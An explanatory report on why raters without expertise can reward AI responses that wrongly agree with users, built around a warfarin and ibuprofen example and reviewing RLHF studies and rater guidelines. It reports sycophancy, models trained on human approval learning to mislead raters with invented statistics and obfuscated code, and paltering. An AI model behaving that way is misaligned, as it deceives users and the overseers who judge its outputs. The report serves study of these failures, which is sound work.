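# How raters who do not know the answer can judge whether an AI should disagree with a user

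## What a rater decides when the user is wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. Developers first train them to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then train them further to answer people well. In one common form of this further training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and adjust the assistant until it produces more responses like the ones people pick. RLHF suits qualities that people recognise easily but would struggle to write down as rules. It works less well when one response is better because of a fact that the person choosing does not know.

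Suppose a man with a sore back takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. He tells the assistant that ibuprofen is safe for him because it acts on inflammation, not clotting, and asks how often he can take it. He is wrong, because ibuprofen impairs the platelets that help clots form and can irritate the stomach lining, so taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant produces two responses. One tells him he is right, restates his reasoning in better prose and gives him a dosing schedule. The other tells him the combination is risky, explains why, and refers him to his doctor or pharmacist.

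The rater, who scores or compares the responses, has no medical training. Both responses are fluent and confident, and the man's argument that different mechanisms rule out an interaction sounds reasonable. The rater may pick the first response, which wrongly agrees with him, over the second, which corrects him. Enough choices like that can teach an assistant sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correcting.

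### From one choice to a trained assistant

The rater's choice enters the training data as a preference pair, which consists of the two responses to the prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. The reason for the choice is usually lost, so the entry is the same whether the rater believed the agreeing response, found it warmer, or chose it at random.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps by which raters' judgments shape an assistant. First, raters rank responses. Second, where several raters judged the same responses, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any response. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train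 the assistant directly on pairs of ranked responses, but they depend on the same human choices.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training runs the formula backwards, by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing response to the man on warfarin, the best-fitting lead for that response is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The average of such leads, over all the prompts where the user is wrong, is the reward gap. When it is positive, training pulls the assistant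 towards wrong agreement.

Training could turn a modest majority among raters into something close to a fixed habit in the assistant. Developers normally restrain the last step of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a number β sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal solution, the assistant gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to agree with the man or to correct him. With β at 1, the raters' 60–40 split produces a 60–40 split in behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of agreeing become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. Real training stops short of the ideal, so this figure is only an illustration.

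Ignorance alone would not produce that majority. If a fifth of the raters know about the interaction and always choose the correction, while the rest guess at random, the correction wins 60% of the time. For the wrong agreement to win, the rest would have to choose it more than 62.5% of the time, so something in the responses or in the raters would have to bias their guesses. The next section describes experiments in which raters sometimes chose the wrong agreement.

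### Why a bonus for disagreeing does not help

A user may be right or wrong, and a response may agree or disagree in either case, so rewarding disagreement would also reward responses that disagree with a user who is right.

| | Response agrees | Response disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Warranted agreement | Unwarranted pushback |
| User is wrong | Wrong agreement | Correction |

Another patient on warfarin might say that an occasional ordinary dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) is the better choice for her headache. She is right, as doctors generally prefer it for people on warfarin. Her message and the man's look alike to a rater without medical training, because both people sound sure about their medicines. So the agreeing response will probably lead by about the same margin in both conversations, say 0.4. If every response that disagrees gets a bonus of 0.3, the agreeing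 response still wins in both. If the bonus is 0.5, the disagreeing response wins in both, so the man is corrected but the woman is also talked out of a sensible decision.

A bonus for disagreeing gives no information about which of the two patients is right, however large it is. If users are right more often than not, which seems likely for most everyday questions, the larger bonus creates more errors than it removes. Any method that works has to bring in knowledge of the facts, whether from the rater's own care, an expert, tools that help a non-expert to check, or someone who repairs the data later.

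### Who does the rating

Raters differ widely in how likely they are to have that knowledge. User-raters, who judge responses to their own prompts, are at one end of the range. On public platforms such as Chatbot Arena, they type a prompt, see two anonymous responses and vote. In ordinary products, they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In the warfarin case, the user-rater is about the worst judge available because he believes the false claim. Developers do act on such feedback. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March 2026 update to ChatGPT "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

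Developers can also pay crowdworkers to play the user. In 2022, Anthropic had workers talk with an early assistant and choose between its replies. Coyne notes that Anthropic picked these workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, did not filter them by how well they agreed with anyone, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. These workers are also user-raters, although they may not believe the false claims they type.

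OpenAI took a different approach with InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that other people had written, so they were independent raters with no beliefs of their own to defend. OpenAI screened them partly by comparing their rankings with its researchers' and, as Coyne reports, applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. This selects for people who judge as the researchers do, whether or not they know about warfarin.

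An expert rater, chosen for tested or credentialed knowledge of the subject, would settle the case in seconds. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that expert reviewers preferred its o3-pro model to the earlier o3 in science, education, programming, business and writing help. But experts are scarce, and training a model takes far more judgements than comparing two finished ones.

### What a rating is for

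Whether an untrained rater is the wrong person for the job depends on what her role is, which developers seldom specify. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three possible roles. On the extension account, raters stand in for the system's designers, who cannot judge every case themselves. A rater should choose as the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they like. On the evidence account, a rating is evidence about something that does not depend on the designers' wishes, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive, so designers who disregard the rating are disregarding evidence. On the authority account, raters who form a random or representative sample of the public have some authority to decide how the system behaves because of who they are, whether or not they have found a correct answer.

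Coyne recommends the evidence account for questions of fact. His example, whether a model's judgement about a medication dosage is correct, is close to the one here. Expertise matters most on this account because a rating is only as good as the rater's means of knowing the answer, and Coyne accepts that a developer may have to exclude people who lack those means. Choosing experts would make no sense on the authority account because it would bias the sample. On the extension account, the developer should look for raters who resemble the designers.

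His reason for the dosage example is that designers know no more than their raters. That seems to be only half of what the argument needs. An ordinary contractor knows no more than the designers either, and her vote on the warfarin question is very weak evidence about pharmacology.

Adding more raters doesn't reliably make up for this either. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter does better than chance. Eleven raters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Developers often check their data by measuring how well raters agree, and Coyne considers this a suitable check for facts, since agreement suggests convergence on a real standard.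 But raters will also agree if they all find the man's argument plausible. Known-answer items, which are test questions whose established answers are hidden from raters, would expose this problem, as long as the answers come from pharmacology and not from the designers' own impressions.

Politics is an exception. Coyne grants that who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but he applies the authority account to whether an assistant should answer it or decline. So the evidence account covers drug interactions but may not cover every false belief a user can hold.

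He also asks, but does not answer, whether sycophancy comes partly from running a rating process on the wrong account of what ratings show. With the warfarin pair, for example, a developer could ask which response people prefer and then treat the votes as evidence of which response is true. Coyne would have developers rate separate qualities, with different raters and instructions for each, so that the agreeing response could win on warmth and still lose on accuracy. He leaves open how much each score should count, but points out that a single overall rating already weights these qualities in a way nobody has examined.

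### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

On the extension account, where raters only have to copy the developer's preferences, they still need expertise if the developer prefers the truth. In that case, Coyne argues, the developer should choose raters for their ability to track the truth. Going by their published rules, OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer the truth.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows an assistant to acknowledge why a user might hold a view but not to "change its stance solely to agree with the user" (OpenAI, 2025). On objective questions, the facts in a response should stay the same however the user phrases the question, which rules out both wrong agreement and unwarranted pushback. The document also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and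 wrong, confident and wrong. A rater who picks the agreeing response for the man on warfarin has ranked a confident wrong answer above a confident right one. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, in part to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), calls for Claude to be honest with people even when they would rather hear something else, and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Anthropic counts deliberate vagueness to placate someone as a breach of honesty, so a vague half-agreement with the man on warfarin would be unacceptable here too. Claude may choose what to emphasise and how to put it kindly. It should also express no more confidence than the evidence supports and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Both requirements weigh against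 contradicting a user for the sake of it.

Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. It quotes OpenAI's explanation, which mentions changes meant to "better incorporate user feedback".

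### How much training still depends on human choices

Reward now comes from other sources as well as human comparisons. A language model can compare responses using written principles, and developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically. No developer appears to have published how much of its reward comes from each source. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant method and AI feedback a major new trend that is cheaper and did about as well or better in early benchmark studies. But his source for "dominant" is a 2024 commentary, and training on checkable answers has grown considerably since then.

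The companies' disclosures are piecemeal. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses, which is what raters do. The user feedback that OpenAI credited in March 2026 was more about conversational style than facts. Perhaps people now mostly judge style while machines judge substance, but that is a guess based on a few sentences in company announcements.

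Advice about warfarin would fit awkwardly into such a division in any case, because it combines a fact with open-ended advice that no program can mark the way it marks a sum. An AI grader may well have information about the interaction that a crowdworker lacks. But its information comes largely from its initial training text, which contains popular mistakes as well as pharmacology, and if its developer also trained it on human preferences, it may have picked up the raters' tendency to favour agreement.

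## Why a confident wrong agreement can beat a correct correction

A rater who knows nothing about platelets still has to choose between the two responses to the man on warfarin, so she judges by what she can see. The agreeing response sounds knowledgeable about the drug because it makes flat statements and gives a dosing schedule. The correction hedges about the dose and the patient, and it may seem less friendly to her because it tells the man he is wrong.

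Judging an answer by its fluency and detail works tolerably well in ordinary life, because people who know a subject usually talk about it more fluently and in more detail than people who don't. These cues are weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, which can write a fluent, detailed defence of almost any claim. They may even mislead raters. An honest account of a drug interaction needs qualifications that a false reassurance doesn't, and those qualifications can make the correction look weaker.

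### What raters go by when they cannot check

An assured tone makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions about tone to some of the requests. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts for overall quality, and another marked whether they contained various kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

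The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the tone was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. Raters may therefore judge a careful correction to be less accurate than it is because it sounds careful.

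More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which way the causation runs, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. The comparison with their own error marking is better evidence, although they marked the texts for their own study and concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

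The same study may help explain how raters could mistake courtesy for accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked these responses down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though being irrelevant does not make a response's facts less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression early and that it influences their more specific judgements. If so, raters might also judge a response's pharmacology more favourably because it is kind to the man with the sore back. That is an extrapolation, because the researchers did not vary courtesy on its own.

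Even when raters noticed factual errors, they did not penalize them heavily. When Hosking and colleagues used the errors raters marked to predict overall quality scores, refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A correction may therefore get little credit for being right, and it may also lose points because declining to give the man his dosing schedule can look like a refusal.

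Raters also seem to dislike admissions of doubt, though they don't seem to favour extra certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets behind an open-source reward model for phrases that express certainty or uncertainty. Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected responses, and plain text tended to beat emphatic text.

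These effects are small, and some of the dislike of hedging may be justified. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions and told them to express their confidence. The hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%, so a rater who marks down hedging is using a cue that carries information about accuracy. The cue misleads her in cases like the warfarin one, where a model hedges because the subject calls for it and not because it understands the subject poorly.

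A wrong agreement doesn't need emphasis to sound confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities along with the opening words of an AI's response, but not the answer itself. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether it began emphatically or with a plain phrase like "The answer is". After a hedged opening, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A rater comparing two responses often can't look the answer up, so she can act on her doubt only by voting against the response that raised it.

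Reward models, too, score hedged answers lower. *Relying on the Unreliable* also tested an open-source reward model on short openings, and it gave plain ones an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wrong answers stated directly with wrong answers that expressed uncertainty, and every reward model in the study scored the direct ones significantly higher. OpenAI's Model Spec instead ranks a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty above one stated confidently.

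Experiments on people's trust in AI are consistent with these preference data. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which varies the tone of AI explanations independently of their errors, treats it as well established that hedging lowers trust and that confident wording raises it even for wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the benefit of hedging. Its 210 participants read the record of a puzzle game in which a "Worker" places pieces on a "Helper's" instructions, and judged the Worker's latest move from the message that came with it. The Worker placed only 36% of pieces correctly in these games. With a generic message, participants rated the moves' correctness at 77.6 out of 100 on average and accepted 78.3% of the wrong ones. With a hedged message, the average rating fell to 56.1 and they accepted 36.4% of the wrong moves. Hedging also made them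 better at telling right moves from wrong ones, but the same wording would probably have lost the response votes in a preference pair.

In that experiment, messages that described the move more fully made participants more sceptical, and they accepted 57.1% of the wrong moves. Perhaps the effect of detail depends on whether readers can use it. Participants could compare the description of a move with the instruction they had just read, but an untrained rater has nothing to compare a dosing schedule with, so the schedule can only make the answer seem more expert.

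### How many raters have to know the answer

An invented example shows how many knowledgeable raters it takes to outweigh these cues. Suppose raters who know about the interaction pick the correction 95% of the time, allowing for the odd slip, and everyone else picks it 35% of the time. The second figure is below 50% because the visible cues favour the wrong agreement. If a share q of the raters know the answer, the correction's share of the votes is

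0.95q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.60q

This equals one half when q = 0.25. When q is lower, the wrong agreement wins, even though no rater prefers a false answer and some know the correct one.

If the developer takes the majority of several independent votes, the correction wins as often as this:

| Raters who know | Single vote | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | about 33% | about 3% |
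| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% | about 76% | over 99% |

As Condorcet's theorem predicts, a larger panel helps only when the correction already wins more than half of single votes.

An average over all prompts can hide the problem. Suppose half of a developer's prompts are about everyday matters, where 90% of raters know the answer, and half are about specialist matters, where 10% do. Overall, half the raters know the answer, and the correction wins 65% of single votes, as in the bottom row of the table. But a majority of five raters picks the correction about 66% of the time, not 76%. Using five raters instead of one raises the correction's win rate on everyday prompts from 89% to about 99%, but lowers it on specialist prompts from 41% to about 33%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would see a slight improvement.

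The break-even point depends heavily on how the responses look to raters who don't know the answer. If these raters pick the correction a share g of the time, the share of all raters who must know the answer for the correction to break even is (0.5 − g)/(0.95 − g). Raising g from 35% to 45% with a clearer and warmer correction would cut that share from 25% to 10%. A more persuasive wrong agreement that lowered g to 20% would raise it to 40%. The correction is therefore more likely to win if more raters know the answer or if it is more persuasive to those who don't.

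### The 266 misconceptions

An experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) comes close to the warfarin case. Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, including the claims that carrots improve night vision and that the sun looks yellow from space. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular falsehoods, and about 50 from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

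The researchers showed crowdworkers two responses to a misconception, one that wrongly agreed and argued for it and one that explained why it was false, and asked which was better. Five people judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons. The raters worked independently, with minimal instructions, and were not allowed to check facts online. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, wanted to see how well people could supervise an assistant on subjects outside their expertise.

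The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably at the harder levels. The researchers list asking more people as one possible remedy. Going by the voting example, that would help with the easier misconceptions, but it would make the wrong agreement more likely to win wherever it already had more than half the votes.

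Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the wrong agreement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the wrong agreement higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds because the bare corrections were single hedged sentences, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", competing with a full paragraph of argument. They gave no reasons, so a reward model that favored explanation and penalized doubt would score them low whatever it had learned about truth. The drop from 95% suggests that adding an explanation helps a correction a great deal. The 45% figure is more worrying because both sides gave arguments in that comparison.

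In a further test, the researchers let the reward model choose among many responses instead of two. They prompted a model to argue for each misconception, drew 4,096 responses and selected the one the reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Even with such a prompt, a model occasionally produces a response that refutes the claim. Best-of-N sampling made the selected responses more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was still a wrong agreement about 75% of the time. Always selecting a truthful response when there was one would have lowered that to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a wrong agreement above an available truthful response.

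The wrong agreements that the crowdworkers saw were unusually persuasive, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary ratings. Sharma and colleagues told the model that its goal was "to deceive and fool humans", drew 4,096 attempts for each misconception and used a reward model to select the best. They describe no such selection for the corrections. Few wrong agreements in real training data will be that polished, so the results are closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often raters go wrong. The researchers defend the choice by arguing that a very capable but sycophantic assistant might write this well.

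The measure of difficulty is also odd. The researchers use the probability that Claude 2 assigned to a misconception being true as a stand-in for how likely a person is to believe it. But this probability was below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions. The eight levels are about the same size, so roughly the first six differ only in how far below 1% the probability was. The hardest level also contains some claims that are more arguable than false, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. A rater who sides with the user on that claim isn't clearly wrong. The researchers admit that some of their misconceptions may be true and call the dataset a proof of concept.

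None of this shows whether the crowdworkers were fooled by the arguments or simply liked agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response a rater chose. However, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, find that the preference for validating responses is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate.

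### When training improves the argument and not the answer

Critics of the misconception experiment could say that an assistant argues well for falsehoods only when told to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has the same effect without that instruction. They trained small language models on two tasks and measured how well people could judge the output before and after training.

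In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model received a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), a question about it and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the model had to write a program that solved a problem. Instead of using a reward model, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that their raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

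The raters were not careless. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the Python programming task, they hired 10 students with experience in the language. Raters had 3 minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run and test. They earned more when they were right. Neither task included a user's stated belief, so a wish to agree with the user can't explain the raters' mistakes.

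Training made people approve the models' output more often, while its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose in every setting:

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

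The paper's summary gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved 50 to 62% more of the wrong outputs than before. With the task-specific reward model, their overall error rate on the reading questions reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing, as it was for the uninformed raters in the voting example.

The raters still made an effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, as they had before, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers they were judging had changed. Before training, the model's arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves or used invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case,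 it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the rater had thought of while failing most of the official ones.

Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. They found that the code had cut the reading passages short during training. Using GPT-4o to judge the shortened passages, they estimated that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. So the model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, the reward model could not have identified it, and there was little left to learn except how to sound plausible. The programming task had the same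 fault in a milder form, with around a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They restored the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

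Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real raters with little time can't check a long text either. The critics answered that the paper never mentions these restrictions, and that judges in the earlier work it builds on had other aids. They seem right that the experiment does not show what standard training does. But their criticism does not invalidate the measurements of the raters. Even with the passage in front of them and money at stake, the raters approved up to 70% of the wrong answers that these models had learned to defend.

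The fault that Chandna and colleagues found also resembles this report's main example, because a reward model that scores an argument without the story is in much the same position as a rater who scores medical advice without knowing pharmacology. The comparison is weaker for the assistant, since a modern assistant probably knows the facts about warfarin, while the model in the experiment mostly lacked the facts it needed. The most relevant test would pair a well-informed assistant with an uninformed judge. The rerun did not test that combination, because it either gave the passage to both or withheld it from both.

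*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence that an AI's responses can win more approval while becoming less honest. It compared models before and after training on human feedback. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the share of responses that evaluators gave a perfect score rose to more than 80%. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked also became more frequent, including unsupported claims and paltering, which is misleading people with literally true statements. On a benchmark of political neutrality, weasel words increased the most, by about 9.8%. This complicates the idea that raters punish every sign of doubt, because an assistant can also please people by being vague, provided the vagueness doesn't sound like uncertainty.

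## First view: tell raters to put truthfulness above helpfulness

The easiest remedy is to tell raters to put truthfulness above helpfulness. A developer can write this rule in an afternoon and apply it to every prompt without replacing any raters. If the developer asks only which response is better, each rater has to decide how to weigh accuracy against warmth or completeness. The crowdworkers who judged the 266 misconceptions had minimal instructions, so some of their mistakes may reflect an unclear question rather than a lack of knowledge.

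Even familiar criteria need explaining. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings often don't reflect real preferences, partly because people read the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater could know all about warfarin and still choose the response that reassures the man. She would probably make the same choice if shown the pair again, so a test of her consistency wouldn't reveal the problem, and the developer would have to reword the question.

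Some evidence suggests that rewording the instructions works. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge responses to prompts containing images. Three experts, hired at $250 an hour, judged each example. In pilot rounds, some experts flagged ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and spelled out what those were. Unanimous verdicts on whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75%. For comparisons between two responses, what the researchers call the rate of non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

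That is a sizeable gain. If the three experts judged independently and were equally likely to depart from the standard verdict, each one's chance of doing so would have fallen from about 15% to 9%. But Yasunaga and colleagues were improving their instructions without running a controlled trial, and they measured agreement rather than accuracy. Their annotators also already knew the subjects. The result suggests that clearer instructions help people who can spot an error agree on whether it matters, but untrained raters also need help spotting the error.

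Instructions may also affect the finished model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the model sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, but they didn't test that explanation. If they were right, a line in the instructions outweighed the mild dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues found in other preference data.

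### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

OpenAI's contractors had written instructions when they judged the finished InstructGPT models in 2022. They had to check that each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks the last two mattered more than the first. A more helpful output could still win, but only if it met three conditions together:

- it was much more helpful than the other output;
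- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task did not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

The man's question about ibuprofen does not meet the last condition, so a rater who knows that the response that agrees with him is false has no excuse for choosing it.

OpenAI also told raters how to judge replies to a user with a false belief. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should refute the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." Without this example, a rater might mistake a vague reply that avoids contradicting the user for tact or caution.

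The advice for borderline cases was weaker. Raters were supposed to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task. That question encourages raters to put themselves in the user's place, and the man on warfarin would presumably prefer the dosing schedule.

OpenAI used the opposite order when it collected the ratings for training InstructGPT, telling contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers explained that a different order would have required difficult design decisions. For instance, they were considering training the model to refuse some requests, but feared it would start refusing innocuous ones. They reversed the order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

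InstructGPT therefore can't show whether a truth-first rule improves training, since OpenAI used the rule only to grade the result. The model sometimes went along with false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, attributed one to "some experts", and only then mentioned that no hard scientific evidence supported them. OpenAI's researchers blamed the small number of training prompts with false premises. Having raters put helpfulness first during training may have contributed too, although those raters evidently still rewarded some truth, since most of the trained models were slightly more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

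### What other developers have asked for

Apple appears to use a stricter version of the rule. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked manual from January 2025 for people who rate a digital assistant's replies. Apple had not responded to the outlet's request for comment. Raters score each reply separately before they compare two, and truthful, safe replies should always outrank misleading or harmful ones, however eloquent. The rating software partly enforces this by not letting raters give the top satisfaction score to a reply they have marked as less than fully truthful.

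The lock makes it harder for a rater to forgive an error she has noticed. But it depends on her own mark for truthfulness, so it would not stop a rater who believed the man's theory about ibuprofen. Apple's guidelines also seem inconsistent. According to Search Engine Land, an emotionally aware reply may outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better in context. Apple's raters also have to consider which reply they would prefer if they had made the request, much as OpenAI's raters did in 2022.

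Some instructions leave truth out altogether. *Project Omni*, an undated set of labelling instructions that names no company, covers conversations with AI characters. Raters choose between two responses largely by whether they would enjoy continuing the conversation. Responses with very poor grammar or fluency can't win, but there is no similar rule against false ones. Raters also flag "preachy" replies, including those that lecture or condescend. In one example, a user thinking of getting a dog receives two similar lists of breeds. The preferred reply opens by calling dog ownership a wonderful experience, while the "preachy" one opens with "If you are absolutely sure". Factual accuracy may matter less in entertainment, but the project also allows prompts about personal problems. A rater following these instructions could easily count a justified correction as preaching.

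OpenAI's Clinton example is the clearest instruction in these documents about correcting a user. Apple's general rule would cover that case, but Search Engine Land's account includes no example of a user who is wrong.

### The rule applied to the man on warfarin

Suppose the untrained rater is using OpenAI's evaluation instructions. She first compares truthfulness and judges the responses equal, because both accounts of ibuprofen sound possible to her. The ban on trading away truth in medical matters therefore doesn't affect her choice, and she moves on to helpfulness. The man asked how often he can take ibuprofen, and only the agreeing response gives him a schedule, so following the instructions correctly leads her to pick it, even though it is dangerous.

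Under this rule, a rater prefers the response she believes is clearly more truthful. If the two seem about equally truthful, she prefers the more helpful one. When she has no view about which is more truthful, she therefore chooses by helpfulness, as she would without the rule. If a confident tone has wrongly persuaded her that the response agreeing with the user is clearly more truthful, the rule does harm, because the correction's other merits can no longer make up for her mistake.

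Wen's raters judged only correctness and earned more when they were right, which gave them a stronger reason to focus on truth than any truth-first rule would. They still approved up to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. Telling raters to put truth first can't do much if they are already trying to judge correctness and can't tell which answers are wrong.

The requirement to avoid harm might still lead a rater to choose the correction in this case. Even if she knows no pharmacology, she can see that a needless warning would deprive the man of some pain relief, while a false reassurance could injure him. OpenAI's list of harmful behaviour includes bad real-world advice, so she could reasonably choose the warning. However, the same reasoning would lead her to choose a needless warning for the woman who rightly prefers paracetamol, just as a bonus for disagreeing would. A developer might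 accept that trade-off for medicines, where an unnecessary call to a pharmacist is less harmful than a bleed. But the requirement doesn't help raters judge a claim like the one about carrots and night vision, where neither response is likely to hurt anyone.

### What the rule can fix

The rule helps when a rater notices an error and would otherwise forgive it. This may be fairly common, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters penalised factual errors only lightly even when they noticed them.

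An invented example shows how much the rule could help. Suppose that when raters who know about the interaction are asked which response is better, they choose the correction only 60% of the time, because some of them like the friendlier response. A truth-first rule raises that to 95%. Raters who don't know about the interaction choose the correction 35% of the time, as before. The last column adds a possible side effect, in which asking about truth makes these raters pay more attention to how sure each response sounds, and they choose the correction only 30% of the time.

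| Raters who know | Correction's share, no rule | With the rule | With the rule and the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| 30% | 42.5% | 53.0% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

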